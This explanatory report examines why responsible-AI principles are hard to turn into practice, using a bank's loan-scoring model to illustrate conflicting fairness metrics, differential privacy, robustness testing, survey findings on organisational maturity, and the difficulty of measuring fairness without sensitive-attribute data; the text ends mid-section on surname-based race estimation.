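# Why responsible-AI principles are hard to put into practice in large organisations and across society

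## What responsible-AI principles are and who has to apply them

Responsible AI (RAI) covers the principles, roles, processes and tools with which organisations try to keep AI systems fair, private, robust, transparent and accountable. A principle here is a general value an organisation commits to, such as fairness, without stating how to test for it. Most large companies that build or use AI now have a list of principles, but it is much harder to find out what effect the list has on a given product. Researchers call the difference between a company's principles and what it does in practice the principles-to-practices gap.

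### Six principles and one loan model

Consider a bank that scores loan applications with a machine-learning model. The model learns from old loans which kinds of borrower repaid and gives every new applicant a score, and the bank lends to people above a cut-off. Six principles appear on most lists, and for this bank they amount to roughly the following:

- Fairness: the model does not put applicants at an unjustified disadvantage because of race, sex, disability or another trait that law or policy protects.
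- Privacy: the bank uses personal data, including data for training the model, only in ways that applicants know about and have some control over.
- Robustness: the scores stay reliable when conditions change, as in a recession, or when someone feeds the model false information.
- Transparency: the bank tells applicants that a model scores them, explains in broad terms how it works, and lets auditors inspect it.
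- Accountability: a named person answers for the model's results, with the authority to stop it and the duty to put mistakes right.
- Human oversight: a member of staff can review and overturn a score, and a refused applicant has a way to ask for this.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the yearly review of the field from the university's institute for human-centred AI, has a longer list of fourteen, including environmental sustainability and data stewardship. Its example for fairness is also a bank. The bank audits its credit-scoring models for differences in approval and error rates between demographic groups, records what it finds and reduces the bias before release. The bank cannot tell from the word "fairness" which groups to compare, how big a difference is too big, or whether approval rates or error rates matter more when it cannot equalise both.

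Principles also conflict with each other. Stanford HAI points to recent research in which improving privacy reduced fairness and improving safety reduced accuracy, and it finds no framework for making these trade-offs.

### From choosing the problem to switching the model off

*Principles to Practices for Responsible AI* (Schiff, Rakova and colleagues, 2020) uses a life cycle taken from an earlier review by Morley and colleagues. It runs from the business case through design, data, building, testing and deployment to monitoring. Retirement should be the last stage, because a lender may have to justify refusing a loan long after it has switched off the model.

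For the loan model, the cycle starts with an executive and a product manager who want faster decisions. They choose what the model will predict, which affects every later step. Default within two years is much easier to measure than whether a loan would leave the borrower worse off. A data scientist then gathers records of past loans, and a lawyer tells the team which fields it may use and how long it may keep them. The records show repayment only for people whom earlier loan officers approved, a gap that nobody on the team created. Meanwhile, a designer decides what applicants see, including whether the form mentions a model at all and how much a refusal letter explains.

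The data scientist trains the model and compares its errors across groups. An engineer connects it to the bank's application system, where a minor decision, like how to treat a blank income field, can change who gets a loan. An executive or a committee approves the release, perhaps based on a two-page summary. The engineer then watches for failures, while complaints from refused applicants go to customer-service staff who may not know who the data scientist is. When the bank retires the model, the lawyer decides which records to keep in case of a dispute, and the engineer checks that no other system still uses the old scores.

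Nobody in this chain can put a principle into practice alone. Human oversight requires a designer to give applicants a way to appeal and an engineer to build an override, and it still fails if loan officers have only ninety seconds to review each case.

### A hundred lists, and why they did not settle the matter

Many lists of responsible-AI principles appeared between about 2016 and 2020. In *Progressing Towards Responsible AI*, Scantamburlo, Cortés and Schacht (2020) put the total at more than one hundred, from governments, companies and other bodies. Most shared eight themes: privacy, accountability, safety and security, transparency and explainability, fairness, human control, professional responsibility and the promotion of human values. Schiff and colleagues report that more than 20 firms, including Google, Microsoft and IBM, had published such documents by 2019.

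Some firms went into detail. SAP proposed a steering committee and an advisory panel on AI ethics, and IBM gave its employees recommended actions and questions to work through. Other firms' principles were as general as a mission statement. Google's list includes "Be socially beneficial", and the software consultancy Futurice promised to "avoid creating or reinforcing bias", which doesn't specify what its employees should do.

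In 2019 the ethicist Brent Mittelstadt argued that principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI. Schiff and colleagues quote the core of his reasoning, that a principle rarely yields a concrete rule until someone adds facts about the technology, its use and the local norms. The bank cannot tell from "avoid bias" alone whether the model may use an applicant's postcode. Two banks in different countries could reach different answers and both claim in good faith to have followed the principle.

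Other critics doubt that companies are acting in good faith. Greene and colleagues argued that companies push responsibility onto designers and experts so that business decisions escape scrutiny. Hagendorff argued that an economic logic drives firms, and that their engineers have neither systematic training in ethics nor the standing to raise concerns. Schiff and colleagues accept that this may be true of some organisations but prefer a more charitable reading, in which a company is a coalition of people with competing aims, some of them sincere. The disagreement matters because better methods for applying principles will not help much if firms keep those principles vague on purpose.

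Schiff and colleagues offer five charitable explanations for the gap between principles and practice. One is that AI's effects go beyond the few issues engineers usually look for. A bank may check its own model for bias without considering the combined effect on a neighbourhood when every lender in town uses a similar one. Another is the "many hands" problem. The engineer looks after product quality and expects a manager or the compliance staff to handle the social questions, while the manager sees the job as producing revenue.

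Specialists from different disciplines also fail to address each other's concerns. An engineer can choose a fairness metric, apply it and report it openly, and a sociologist will still object that a number can't fully capture the injustice. But the sociologist's own remedy may be to reform the motives of corporations, which an engineer can't do. There are also arguably too many tools. Morley and colleagues found 106 tools and methods, many without practical guidance, and a team with little time can't easily tell which ones work.

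The remaining explanation is that firms separate the staff who handle ethics and compliance from the people who build the model. The ethics and compliance staff may forbid a system that a small change would have fixed, and the builders never learn why.

All five are plausible, but Schiff and colleagues argue from the literature and do not measure how much each one contributes. They also recommend broad impact assessments as a remedy, and their main example is a standard from the engineering association IEEE that they helped to develop.

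### What scale adds

A bank with one model could perhaps manage all this in a weekly meeting, but a large bank also has models for fraud, marketing and debt collection, each with its own team, and the number is growing. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), a global survey of companies, finds that they are using AI in more business functions, with tools that range from chatbots to agents that act on their own across a workflow. Every new system has to go through the same life cycle.

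Organisations have more testing to do when their users speak different languages and dialects. Stanford HAI reports that several leading models lost close to half their accuracy on a Slovenian test of common-sense reasoning when the questions were in a regional dialect. A bank that has checked its loan chatbot only in English, or even in standard Slovenian, knows little about how the chatbot treats a rural customer who writes in dialect.

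Different jurisdictions add their own rules, which overlap but are not the same. In the survey behind the AI Index, 60% of organisations said the GDPR, Europe's data-protection law, influenced their responsible-AI decisions, and 43% cited the EU AI Act. Another 36% cited ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, and 33% cited a framework from NIST, the US standards agency. Some organisations cited more than one of these, so a single model may have to satisfy several documents that use different terms.

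Even a low error rate can also affect many people. Suppose a lender has two million creditworthy applicants a year and its model wrongly refuses 1% of them, or 20,000 people. If the error rate doubles for a minority that makes up 2% of these applicants, or 40,000 people, the model wrongly refuses 400 more of them, but the overall error rate rises only from 1.00% to 1.02%. Someone checking a dashboard that shows only the overall rate is unlikely to notice.

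### Where organisations stand

The broadest figures come from a survey that the AI Index ran with the consulting firm McKinsey. It scores the maturity of organisations' responsible-AI practices on four levels. At level 1 an organisation has developed basic practices, at level 2 it is integrating them, at level 3 it has all the necessary practices in place, and at level 4 it runs a comprehensive and proactive programme. The global average rose from 2.0 to 2.3 between rounds that Stanford HAI dates to 2024 and 2025. Latin America gained most, from 1.8 to 2.2, and Asia-Pacific scored highest at 2.5. The survey has no respondents from China.

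The rise of 0.3 calls for some caution, partly because the two survey waves had different samples. McKinsey's *Insights on responsible AI from the Global AI Trust Maturity Survey* describes the first wave, which reached more than 750 leaders in 38 countries. McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) describes the second, which covered about 500 organisations. It dates the two scores 2025 and 2026, since the second wave ran from December 2025 to January 2026. McKinsey also changed the scoring by adding a category for controls on AI agents, but organisations do poorly in that category, so the addition probably does not explain the rise. A bigger worry is that the respondents are responsible for or expert in AI governance, risk or investment, and many of them are in effect assessing their own work.

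The share of respondents without any RAI policy fell from 24% to 11%. These figures come from a question about the effects of RAI policies that included "have not implemented RAI policies" as an answer, so they show that policies exist but do not show what the policies contain. In the second wave, 36% of respondents credited their policies with better business operations and 25% with fewer incidents, while 20% saw no significant effect.

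Although the maturity score was higher, the share of respondents actively reducing risks to equity and fairness fell from 29% to 22%. The share doing so for inaccuracy rose from 55% to 71%. Organisations seem to be getting better at managing AI risk in general but paying less attention to fairness, which is on nearly every list of principles.

Asked about the main obstacles to RAI, respondents answered as follows, in Stanford HAI's figures:

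| Obstacle | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps in knowledge and training | 51% | 59% |
| Limited resources or budget | 45% | 48% |
| Regulatory uncertainty | 40% | 41% |
| Technical limitations | 32% | 38% |
| Organisational resistance | 22% | 26% |
| Lack of executive support | 16% | 14% |

The knowledge gap may be growing because firms that have only just adopted a policy are discovering what they cannot yet do, rather than because people know less than before. The low figure for executive support may be unreliable, given who filled in the survey.

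### What practitioners report

Practitioners, meaning anyone in an organisation who builds, tests, designs, reviews or manages AI systems, give a less reassuring account. The fullest collection of their reports is *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, August 2026), which reviews 161 studies. The team started with 45 papers it already knew, searched four computer-science databases by keyword, and ran targeted searches in databases for other fields, such as PubMed, where it looked at the first 300 results per query. It then followed citations in both directions until it found nothing new. The review includes only peer-reviewed studies that gathered evidence from people in industry, so it excludes papers that merely propose a tool and studies of public-sector developers alone.

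The search covered 2018 to August 2025. It found two papers from 2019 and 49 from 2024, so the field is young and most of its evidence is recent. Interviews were used in 106 of the studies, with 27 participants on average, and only two studies ran controlled experiments, so the review mostly collects what practitioners say about their work. Five of the nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and all nine have published papers that met the criteria for inclusion, so they are partly reviewing their own field.

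Deng and colleagues find progress. In studies from 2019 to 2022, many developers did not see fairness or explainability as relevant to their jobs, and some believed their work raised no such issues. Most later participants know about responsible AI and can say why it matters. Companies have created specialist roles, teams test for fairness more routinely, and practitioners use toolkits that many of their predecessors had never heard of. Most of this evidence compares different groups of people at different times, so it is weak evidence of change. Vaast's evidence is stronger because it comes from interviews with the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They described a broad shift towards taking AI ethics seriously.

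The barriers have persisted over the same years. More than 120 of the papers find that even people with RAI tasks often lack the expertise for them, which agrees with the top result in the McKinsey survey. More than 120 also report that companies put RAI work behind other AI development, which is surprising given the survey's 14% for executive support. More than 100 describe tools and guidelines that are too abstract for the product at hand. Schiff and colleagues worried in 2020 that there were too many tools, but a team can evidently have too many and still lack the one it needs. These counts of papers don't measure what share of companies has each problem.

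Practitioners ranked privacy first in all four surveys that compared the principles directly, which is consistent with the influence of existing privacy law. The order of the other principles varied, with fairness and transparency ranking high in two of the surveys and low in the other two.

Most of the 161 studies concern predictive models, such as those that score loan applicants, and few look specifically at generative AI. A bank that offers its borrowers a chatbot therefore has much less research to guide it than it has for its loan-scoring model.

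## Turning a principle into a requirement that can be tested

A requirement is a condition specific enough that a team can check whether a given system meets it. Many statements called requirements are not that specific. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos, 2025) quotes a requirement that a loan approval system ensure applicants "are treated fairly regardless of their financial background". A developer has no way to test this, and a bank could hardly comply with it, since lenders rely mostly on applicants' financial background.

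To turn "be fair" into a test its model can pass or fail, the bank has to decide what the model predicts, which recorded outcome stands in for that, and which groups to compare. It then needs a fairness metric, which is a number that compares a system's outcomes or errors between groups. It also needs a limit on how far the groups may differ and someone with the authority to accept the result. Each of these decisions shifts loans or risk from some people to others, so each is a value judgement even when it looks like an engineering detail.

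### What the model predicts

A bank wants to lend to creditworthy people, but its records don't measure creditworthiness directly. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) describes the usual substitute as the probability of missing a loan payment. That is defensible, although it treats a borrower who pays a week late the same as one who never pays. The team building the model must also decide which inputs it may use and which people the model will score.

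Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, describe how one company made this kind of choice. One of them worked for six months as a data scientist at a large US e-commerce and media firm and conducted more than 50 interviews there. A subsidiary of the firm collected the details of people with poor credit who wanted to finance a car, and sold these "leads" to car dealers. Its managers wanted better leads so that dealers would keep paying.

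Staff agreed that a good lead was one that brought a dealer business, so "quality" came to mean the chance that a particular dealer would finance the person. But few dealers told the company whom they had financed. The team turned to credit scores, which it had for only about a tenth of its leads, and only as ranges such as 476 to 525. Market research suggested that a score over 500 greatly improved a person's chance of getting the loan, so the team redefined a good lead as someone with a credit score above 500. Too many people fell in the 476 to 525 range, which included scores on both sides of 500. The models did barely better than chance, and the company halted the project.

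Matching leads to dealers would have given most applicants some chance of reaching a lender, but it would also have repeated whatever prejudices the dealers had. The 500 cut-off would have hidden everyone below it, though it might have introduced dealers to people they usually ignored. Passi and Barocas do not think either version is clearly fairer. The staff never explicitly debated the question, and the choice depended instead on the available data, the cost of buying more and the needs of the business. A fairness check on the finished model would have come too late to influence it. This was one project, but the researchers saw similar dynamics in others at the firm.

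### The outcome that stands in for it

Social scientists have long had to measure things they can't observe directly, such as intelligence or social class. They call such a thing a construct, and they test whether a number meant to measure it does so. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applies this approach to AI systems and argues that many known harms come from a mismatch between the construct and the number.

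A clear example comes from US health care. Some hospitals offer extra help to patients with complex conditions and use a model to find those with the greatest needs. Many of these models predict the cost of a patient's care rather than the patient's needs, because the records contain costs. Patients with poor access to care cost less than equally sick patients with good access. When Obermeyer and colleagues examined one such model, only 18% of the patients it selected were Black, and Black and white patients with similar predicted costs were not equally healthy.

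An ordinary accuracy test would miss this because the test data contain the same costs as the training data. Passi and Barocas make the general point that when the training and test labels are wrong in the same way, nobody can see the model's mistakes.

Jacobs and Wallach propose checking a measurement's reliability and validity. A measurement is reliable if it stays the same when what it measures has not changed. Britain's Universal Credit benefits system failed this test when it counted two monthly wages of £1,000, paid on March 30 and April 29, as a single month's income of £2,000. A bank that estimates income from thirty days of deposits could make the same mistake. Jacobs and Wallach divide validity into seven aspects. Among other things, the bank would ask whether "default within two years" covers everything it means by a bad loan, since the measure counts a borrower who repays by taking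 out a second, worse loan as a success. It would also ask whether the measure agrees with other trusted measures, and what happens to people once the bank acts on it.

Validity is a matter of degree, so somebody still has to judge whether the stand-in is good enough. Jacobs and Wallach also apply their questions to failures that were already known. This shows that the questions could have exposed those failures, but not that teams who ask them build fairer systems.

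### Which groups, and four ways to compare them

The law usually lists traits but does not define the categories within them. Jacobs and Wallach note that the meaning of race and gender varies between cultures and over time. The bank may also have no data on these traits. Combining traits makes the groups smaller and so harder to test. Two sexes, five ethnic groups and three age bands make 30 groups, so a sample of 2,000 applicants would average fewer than 70 people per group.

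Once the bank has chosen its groups, it can choose among several metrics. In the four below, a "positive" is an approval, and a false positive is an approval for someone who later defaults.

- Statistical parity, also called demographic parity, means equal approval rates: P(approved | group A) = P(approved | group B).
- Equal opportunity means equal true-positive rates, so that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan: P(approved | would repay, A) = P(approved | would repay, B).
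- Equal false-positive rates mean that people who would default have the same chance of a loan: P(approved | would default, A) = P(approved | would default, B).
- Predictive parity means equal precision, so that approved borrowers are equally likely to repay: P(would repay | approved, A) = P(would repay | approved, B).

The names of fairness criteria confuse even specialists. Boufaied and colleagues write that a system is very unlikely to achieve both demographic parity and statistical parity, but these are two names for the same criterion.

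Suppose 1,000 people apply from each of two groups, with these results:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would repay | 500 | 200 |
| Approved | 500 | 200 |
| Approved and repay | 400 | 160 |
| Approved and default | 100 | 40 |
| Precision | 80% | 80% |
| True-positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| Approval rate | 50% | 20% |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 5% |

The bank can say that its model is fair because the table shows that a creditworthy applicant has an 80% chance of a loan in either group, and that an approval is equally reliable in both. A customer from group B can answer that the same table shows that people in group A get loans two and a half times as often, and that bad risks in group A are approved four times as often.

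A different idea of fairness requires a system to treat similar individuals similarly, whatever their group. This avoids the choice between group metrics, but the bank then has to define which applicants are similar, and people disagree about that too.

### Why the metrics conflict

The bank can't repair the table by tuning the model. Call the share of a group that would repay its base rate, p. In a group of N people, the model correctly approves TPR × p × N of them, where TPR is the true-positive rate. Precision then fixes how many wrong approvals come with the correct ones. Dividing those by the (1 − p) × N people who would default gives the false-positive rate:

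FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × TPR

The false-positive rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 20%, for group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 5%, for group B. If precision and the true-positive rate are the same in both groups but the base rates differ, the false-positive rates must differ too, unless the model never approves a defaulter or approves nobody who would repay.

If the bank instead equalises approval rates by raising approvals in group B to 500, at least 300 of those borrowers will default, because only 200 people in the group would repay. If it equalises them by cutting approvals in group A to 200, at least 300 creditworthy people in that group will get no loan. To raise group B's false-positive rate to 20% while still approving 160 good borrowers, the bank would have to lend to 160 people who would default, and precision would fall to 50%.

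Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived this equation to explain a public dispute about COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that defendants rated high-risk were equally likely to reoffend in both groups. Chouldechova checked the data, which covered 6,150 defendants in one Florida county, and found that both claims were true. The reoffending rate was 51% among black defendants and 39% among white defendants, so a score with equal precision for both groups had to have unequal error rates. The imbalance persisted at the higher cut-off for "high risk" that ProPublica's critics preferred.

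Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result about three conditions for scores rather than yes-or-no decisions. Within each group, 70% of the people who score 70% must turn out positive, and likewise for every other score. The people who turn out positive must have the same average score in both groups, and so must the people who turn out negative. All three conditions can hold only if the data permit perfect prediction or the groups have the same base rate. Even meeting them approximately requires being close to one of those two cases. The proof doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so the result would still apply if a bank sent the applications back to human loan officers.

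The conflicts described by the theorems can be small. With base rates of 50% and 48% instead of 50% and 20%, the same precision and true-positive rate would give false-positive rates of 20% and about 18.5%, a gap many banks could accept. The reasons the base rates differ therefore matter. COMPAS counts a new arrest as reoffending, so its base rates partly reflect where the police make arrests. A bank's base rates depend on whom it lent to before and at what interest rate, since expensive loans are harder to repay.

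Jacobs and Wallach conclude that the dispute over COMPAS was about values. ProPublica and Northpointe had different ideas of fairness, and the mathematical form of the argument made it harder for defendants to take part.

### The pass mark and the signature

The bank still needs numbers, including the score above which it lends. That score depends on how many good customers the bank is willing to turn away to avoid one default. Chouldechova cites estimates from criminal justice in which missing a future offender is from 2.6 to more than 15 times as bad as wrongly flagging someone. Such a wide range allows very different cut-offs.

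The bank must also decide how large a difference between groups it will tolerate. No metric specifies a limit, although some laws use a ratio of selection rates, which would be 0.4 in the example. The limit must be one that the bank has enough data to test. In the example, the true-positive rates are equal, but the groups contain only 500 and 200 creditworthy people, so the margin of error on the difference is about plus or minus 6.6 percentage points. To enforce a limit of two points, the bank would need roughly eleven times as many applicants.

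Lenders also never learn whether the people they refused would have repaid. The bank can count its approvals immediately and measure precision when the loans mature, but it has to estimate the true-positive and false-positive rates unless it experiments by lending to some applicants it would normally reject. Predictive parity is therefore easier to check than equal opportunity, although equal opportunity may be the more attractive idea of fairness.

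A testable version of the original principle might then require that, among borrowers approved in the past year, the share who default within two years differ by no more than two percentage points between any two ethnic groups with at least 10,000 approved borrowers each. The head of retail lending would have to approve any exception in writing. A team can check this requirement, but it does not cover small groups or limit the gap in approval rates. It also takes two years to produce a result for new loans, so the bank would have to test a new model on old loans first.

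The signature matters because these choices otherwise fall to whoever is working on the problem. At the car-finance firm, business analysts suggested the 500 cut-off because it made the data easier to sort. Boufaied and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners about projects in 23 countries and found gaps in how teams documented fairness requirements and inconsistencies in how they checked them. Teams often put model performance, missing features and deadlines ahead of fairness.

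### Privacy and the choice of epsilon

Privacy might seem easier, because part of it has an exact definition. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced differential privacy in 2006. Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one includes a particular person's record. A procedure M that involves some randomness, such as training a model with added noise, is ε-differentially private if for every such pair and every set of possible results S:

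P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

One person's record can then change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, where a smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger protection. Suppose a snoop thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain borrower is in the bank's training data. After seeing the model, the snoop can be at most 52.5% sure if ε is 0.1, and 73% sure if ε is 1. If ε is 10, the limit is above 99.99%, which is almost no protection, but the bank could still truthfully say that it uses differential privacy.

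Noise makes published figures less accurate. If the bank publishes the number of defaulters in each postcode, the standard method adds a random error with an average size of 1/ε people. At ε = 0.1 the average error is ten people, which makes the figure useless for a postcode with 12 defaulters but hardly matters for a city with 12,000.

The principle "respect privacy" does not determine which value in this range the bank should choose. That depends on how sensitive the records are, who will see the results, how much accuracy the purpose needs and how often the bank uses the data. Frequency matters because privacy losses add up, so ten releases at ε = 0.1 can together reveal as much as one at ε = 1. The bank must also decide what counts as one record. If it protects each loan separately, a customer with five loans has weaker protection than a customer with one.

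Differential privacy also covers only what outsiders can learn from the results, so a bank could meet a strict epsilon using data it had no right to collect.

### Robust to which change, and by how much

Researchers often define robustness in terms of distance. A model f is robust at an input x if f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ within a distance r of x. This distance is also commonly called epsilon, but it is unrelated to the privacy parameter. In image recognition, r can be a small change in the brightness of each pixel. A loan application has no such natural scale, so somebody has to decide whether £500 of income is a bigger change than one more year in the same job.

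The bank also wants its model to respond to some changes. The score should change if an applicant's income really falls by a third, but not if the applicant typed the figure with a comma in the wrong place. The model receives the same kind of input in both cases, so a requirement has to specify the change and the acceptable response.

Stanford HAI's definition of robustness covers shifts in the data, deliberate attacks and failed components. These call for separate tests, because a model can pass any one of them and fail the others. For a shift, the bank could require that a model trained on good years predict defaults in the last recession to within 20% of the actual number. For an attack, it could limit how many fraudulent applications get through when testers submit invented payslips. For a failed component, it could require that the system refer a case to a person when the credit bureau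 does not respond.

A chatbot's safety rating can depend heavily on how it is tested. Stanford HAI reports that most models rate "good" or "very good" in normal use on AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. When testers deliberately try to get round the safeguards, nearly every score falls, in some cases by a full grade or more. A company that reports only the normal-use grade therefore tells its customers little about how well its model resists attacks.

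### When one principle costs another

Changing a model to meet a privacy requirement may make it fail a fairness requirement. In an experiment described by Stanford HAI, Kemmerzell and Schreiner (2024) trained image classifiers on four sets of face pictures and tried to improve one property at a time. Differential privacy improved privacy scores on all four sets but reduced fairness, explainability and accuracy. Accuracy fell by as much as 33 percentage points in some set-ups. Methods to improve fairness worked only on the most unbalanced set, and they reduced explainability and robustness on all four.

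Wasif and colleagues (2025) found that when several institutions train a model together without sharing their records, protecting privacy harms some more than others. In a test with Alzheimer's scans, stronger privacy protection reduced accuracy by 14.8 percentage points. Missed diagnoses rose by 21.4% at hospitals with less data, because the noise added to protect privacy has a larger effect on small datasets. Methods based on encryption kept fairness steadier but needed two to three times the computing power, so in this case paying for more computing could resolve part of the conflict between privacy and fairness.

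The evidence Stanford HAI cites is more mixed than its conclusion that training for one dimension consistently degraded others. In the experiment with faces, showing the model more varied pictures improved robustness, explainability and accuracy, with only small losses in privacy and fairness. Stanford HAI also cites Cecchini and colleagues (2024), who ranked 11 language models on robustness, accuracy and avoiding toxic text and found no overall winner. But a comparison of finished models can't show that training for one property damaged another, and those models are now old. The studies are good evidence that a bank should recheck every requirement after changing a model to meet one of them. However, they cover narrow tasks, so the bank can't use them to estimate how large the conflict will be for loans.

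### Fair output from a generative model

The four fairness metrics can only be calculated from a decision and an outcome, such as an approval and a repayment, and a chatbot that advises borrowers produces neither. It could treat some customers unfairly by giving them vaguer answers, steering them to more expensive products, refusing more of their questions or taking a colder tone, and each of these would need its own measurement.

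One common test changes a single detail in a question, such as the customer's name, and compares the answers. But identical answers are not always fair. Some Muslim customers want an interest-free mortgage. A chatbot that raises this option because of a customer's name is stereotyping, but never raising it serves those customers badly. The chatbot could mention the option to everybody, but that is a product decision that a fairness metric would not produce. Similarly, when users ask for images of nurses, the system could match the present workforce, show men and women equally often or follow some other rule, and people disagree about which is fair.

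Scoring is difficult too. There are too many answers for people to read, so teams often use another language model to grade them, and its measurements may be wrong. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) examines these graders with Jacobs and Wallach's framework. To apply it, the bank would check whether the grader gives the same answer the same mark a week later, whether its marks agree with those of human raters, and whether "helpful" in its instructions covers what borrowers need. Random errors average out over many answers, but a systematic error, such as a lower mark for replies in dialect, would remain and could either hide unfairness in the chatbot or make a fair chatbot look biased.

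Stanford HAI reports that no standardised data exist for tracking fairness, privacy or explainability over time, so a bank that sets a requirement for its chatbot will probably also have to invent the test.

### Whose priorities

If these choices depend on values, it matters whether the people making them share the values of the people they affect. In *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022) surveyed 743 people chosen to match the US population, 755 online crowdworkers and 175 AI practitioners. Respondents chose the five most important of 12 values, rated several in specific situations and said which should take priority when two conflicted. In one situation, a bank's AI system automatically rejects thousands of loan applications.

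Among the public, 76% put safety in their top five, and more than 60% chose performance, privacy and accountability. Practitioners chose fairness, dignity and inclusiveness more often than the public did, and safety and performance less often. On average, practitioners also rated the values as less important than the public did. When judging specific systems, they rated even fairness lower, although they had picked it more often from the general list.

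All three groups preferred privacy to performance. The public split almost evenly between fairness and performance. Taking the groups together, respondents favoured fairness over performance for the bank and the advertising system, but performance over fairness for medical diagnosis and film recommendations. A company that uses one ranking of principles for all its products would go against these preferences for some of them.

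Liberal respondents were more likely to put fairness ahead of performance, and 52% of the practitioners were liberal-leaning, compared with 26% of the public. Jakesch and colleagues estimate that this political difference accounts for about 27% of the difference in how the two groups valued fairness. People who had experienced discrimination were no more likely than others to choose fairness over performance.

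The practitioner sample is the weak point. Of the 175 practitioners, 156 answered an open call on Twitter, and only 140 remained after attention checks. Once the analysis controls for politics and demographics, practitioners no longer differ significantly from the public in how they weigh fairness against performance. The finding that they rate most values lower than the public does is more robust. Rankings also leave out people's reasons, which *From Values to Frameworks* (2026) explores through interviews with practitioners who work on AI agents.

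Most of this evidence is American. Of the 161 studies Deng and colleagues reviewed, about 80% include participants from the United States and only nine include anyone from Asia. Jakesch and colleagues expect even sharper disagreement in surveys outside the West.

### Writing the choice down

Requirements are still possible despite these difficulties. Researchers in some social science traditions won't measure a construct until everyone agrees on its meaning. Jacobs and Wallach think this is impractical for fairness, and ask only that a team state which meaning it has chosen, so that others can dispute the choice. For conflicts between principles, Jakesch and colleagues similarly suggest that practitioners could follow widely shared preferences by default and justify any departure from them.

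LinkedIn has published a framework that works roughly this way. The company had many products and faced incompatible definitions of fairness, and its engineers needed to know which expectations applied to the AI itself. The framework separates equal treatment by the AI from the wider question of whether the product is equitable, and gives each its own guidelines. If the bank did the same, it might require equal precision from its model, which the model in the example already achieves. A product team would then work on narrowing the gap between approval rates of 50% and 20%, perhaps by offering small starter loans or by counting rent payments as credit history.

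This gives engineers a target they can reach, without assuming that a model can correct every inequality in who applies for credit. But it also lets the bank call its model fair while the second team has no budget. A company that picks its own metric can pick one it already passes, and ProPublica's supporters could say that Northpointe did this. Writing down the chosen metric helps most when outsiders can test the product against it.

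Behzad, Devic and colleagues (2026), working outside LinkedIn, audited Talent Search, the tool recruiters use to find candidates, for gender and racial bias and compared their results with the company's published audits of itself. They had to infer each person's gender and race, and they could not see inside the system. Even so, *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search* reports a problem that the standard metrics do not measure. Some groups' positions in the rankings changed more from day to day, and recruiters can more easily miss a candidate whose position keeps changing.

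## Measuring fairness when data on sensitive traits is missing

To calculate any group fairness metric, a bank must know which group each applicant belongs to, but it has probably never recorded applicants' race, religion or disability. These are protected traits, also called sensitive attributes. Companies that test their own systems often have to infer such traits, as the researchers who audited LinkedIn did with gender and race.

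Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues (2021) studied the difficulty of obtaining data on sensitive traits in *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand*. Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) write in *Beyond Internal Data* that most organisations using AI for decisions still lack protected attributes in their internal datasets. Part of the reason is legal. The GDPR puts extra restrictions on data about ethnic origin, religion and health, but not sex or age, so a European bank can often compare men with women but not one ethnic group with another. Company policy may forbid collection even where the law allows it. Loan applicants asked about their ethnicity may also reasonably suspect that the answer will affect the decision.

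Some laws now require fairness tests. New York City requires independent bias audits of AI used in employment decisions, and the EU AI Act requires strict testing of high-risk systems. Outside auditors can have less data than the bank because, as Ramineni and colleagues point out, privacy rules often stop companies from sharing any with them.

### Asking people

The bank can invite applicants to state their ethnicity on a separate form that loan officers and the model never see. The labels are good because people describe themselves, but the bank gets them only for those who answer. Suppose the bank sends the form after making its decisions, and the model has wrongly refused 200 of a minority's 1,000 creditworthy applicants, or 20%. If half of the approved applicants reply but only a quarter of the refused ones do, the bank hears from 400 approved and 50 refused applicants and calculates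 an error rate of 11%. Sending the form before the decision would remove this bias, although people who distrust the bank may still ignore it.

A low response rate also leaves small groups. Suppose 100 creditworthy members of a minority answer, and the model wrongly refuses such people 10% of the time. The standard error, which is the typical size of the random error in the measured rate, is:

√(0.10 × 0.90 / 100) = 0.03, or 3 percentage points

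The bank could easily measure an error rate anywhere from 4% to 16%. Even if the majority is so large that its measured rate has almost no random error, the measured gap between the groups must reach about 6 points before the bank can rule out chance at the usual 95% level. If the minority's true error rate were 13% and everyone else's were 10%, the check would usually miss the difference.

Reducing the standard error to 1 point would take 900 people, because the error shrinks with the square root of the sample size. The bank could pool several years of data, but the model may have changed during that time. It could also merge small groups, but that could hide a problem that affects only one of them. Testing many groups separately creates false alarms. Even if a model treats 30 groups identically, tests at the 95% confidence level will flag one or two of them on average.

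### Estimating race from a surname and an address

Proxy inference means estimating a person's sensitive attribute from other data. The usual American method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG. It takes a surname and a ZIP code, and uses census tables that show the racial mix of people with each surname and where each racial group lives. For surname s and ZIP code z, the probability that someone belongs to group r is:

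P(r | s, z) = P(r | s) × P(z | r) / Σ P(r′ | s) × P(z | r′)

The denominator sums over all groups r′. The formula is Bayes' rule with the added assumption that, within a racial group, a person's surname is independent of where they live.

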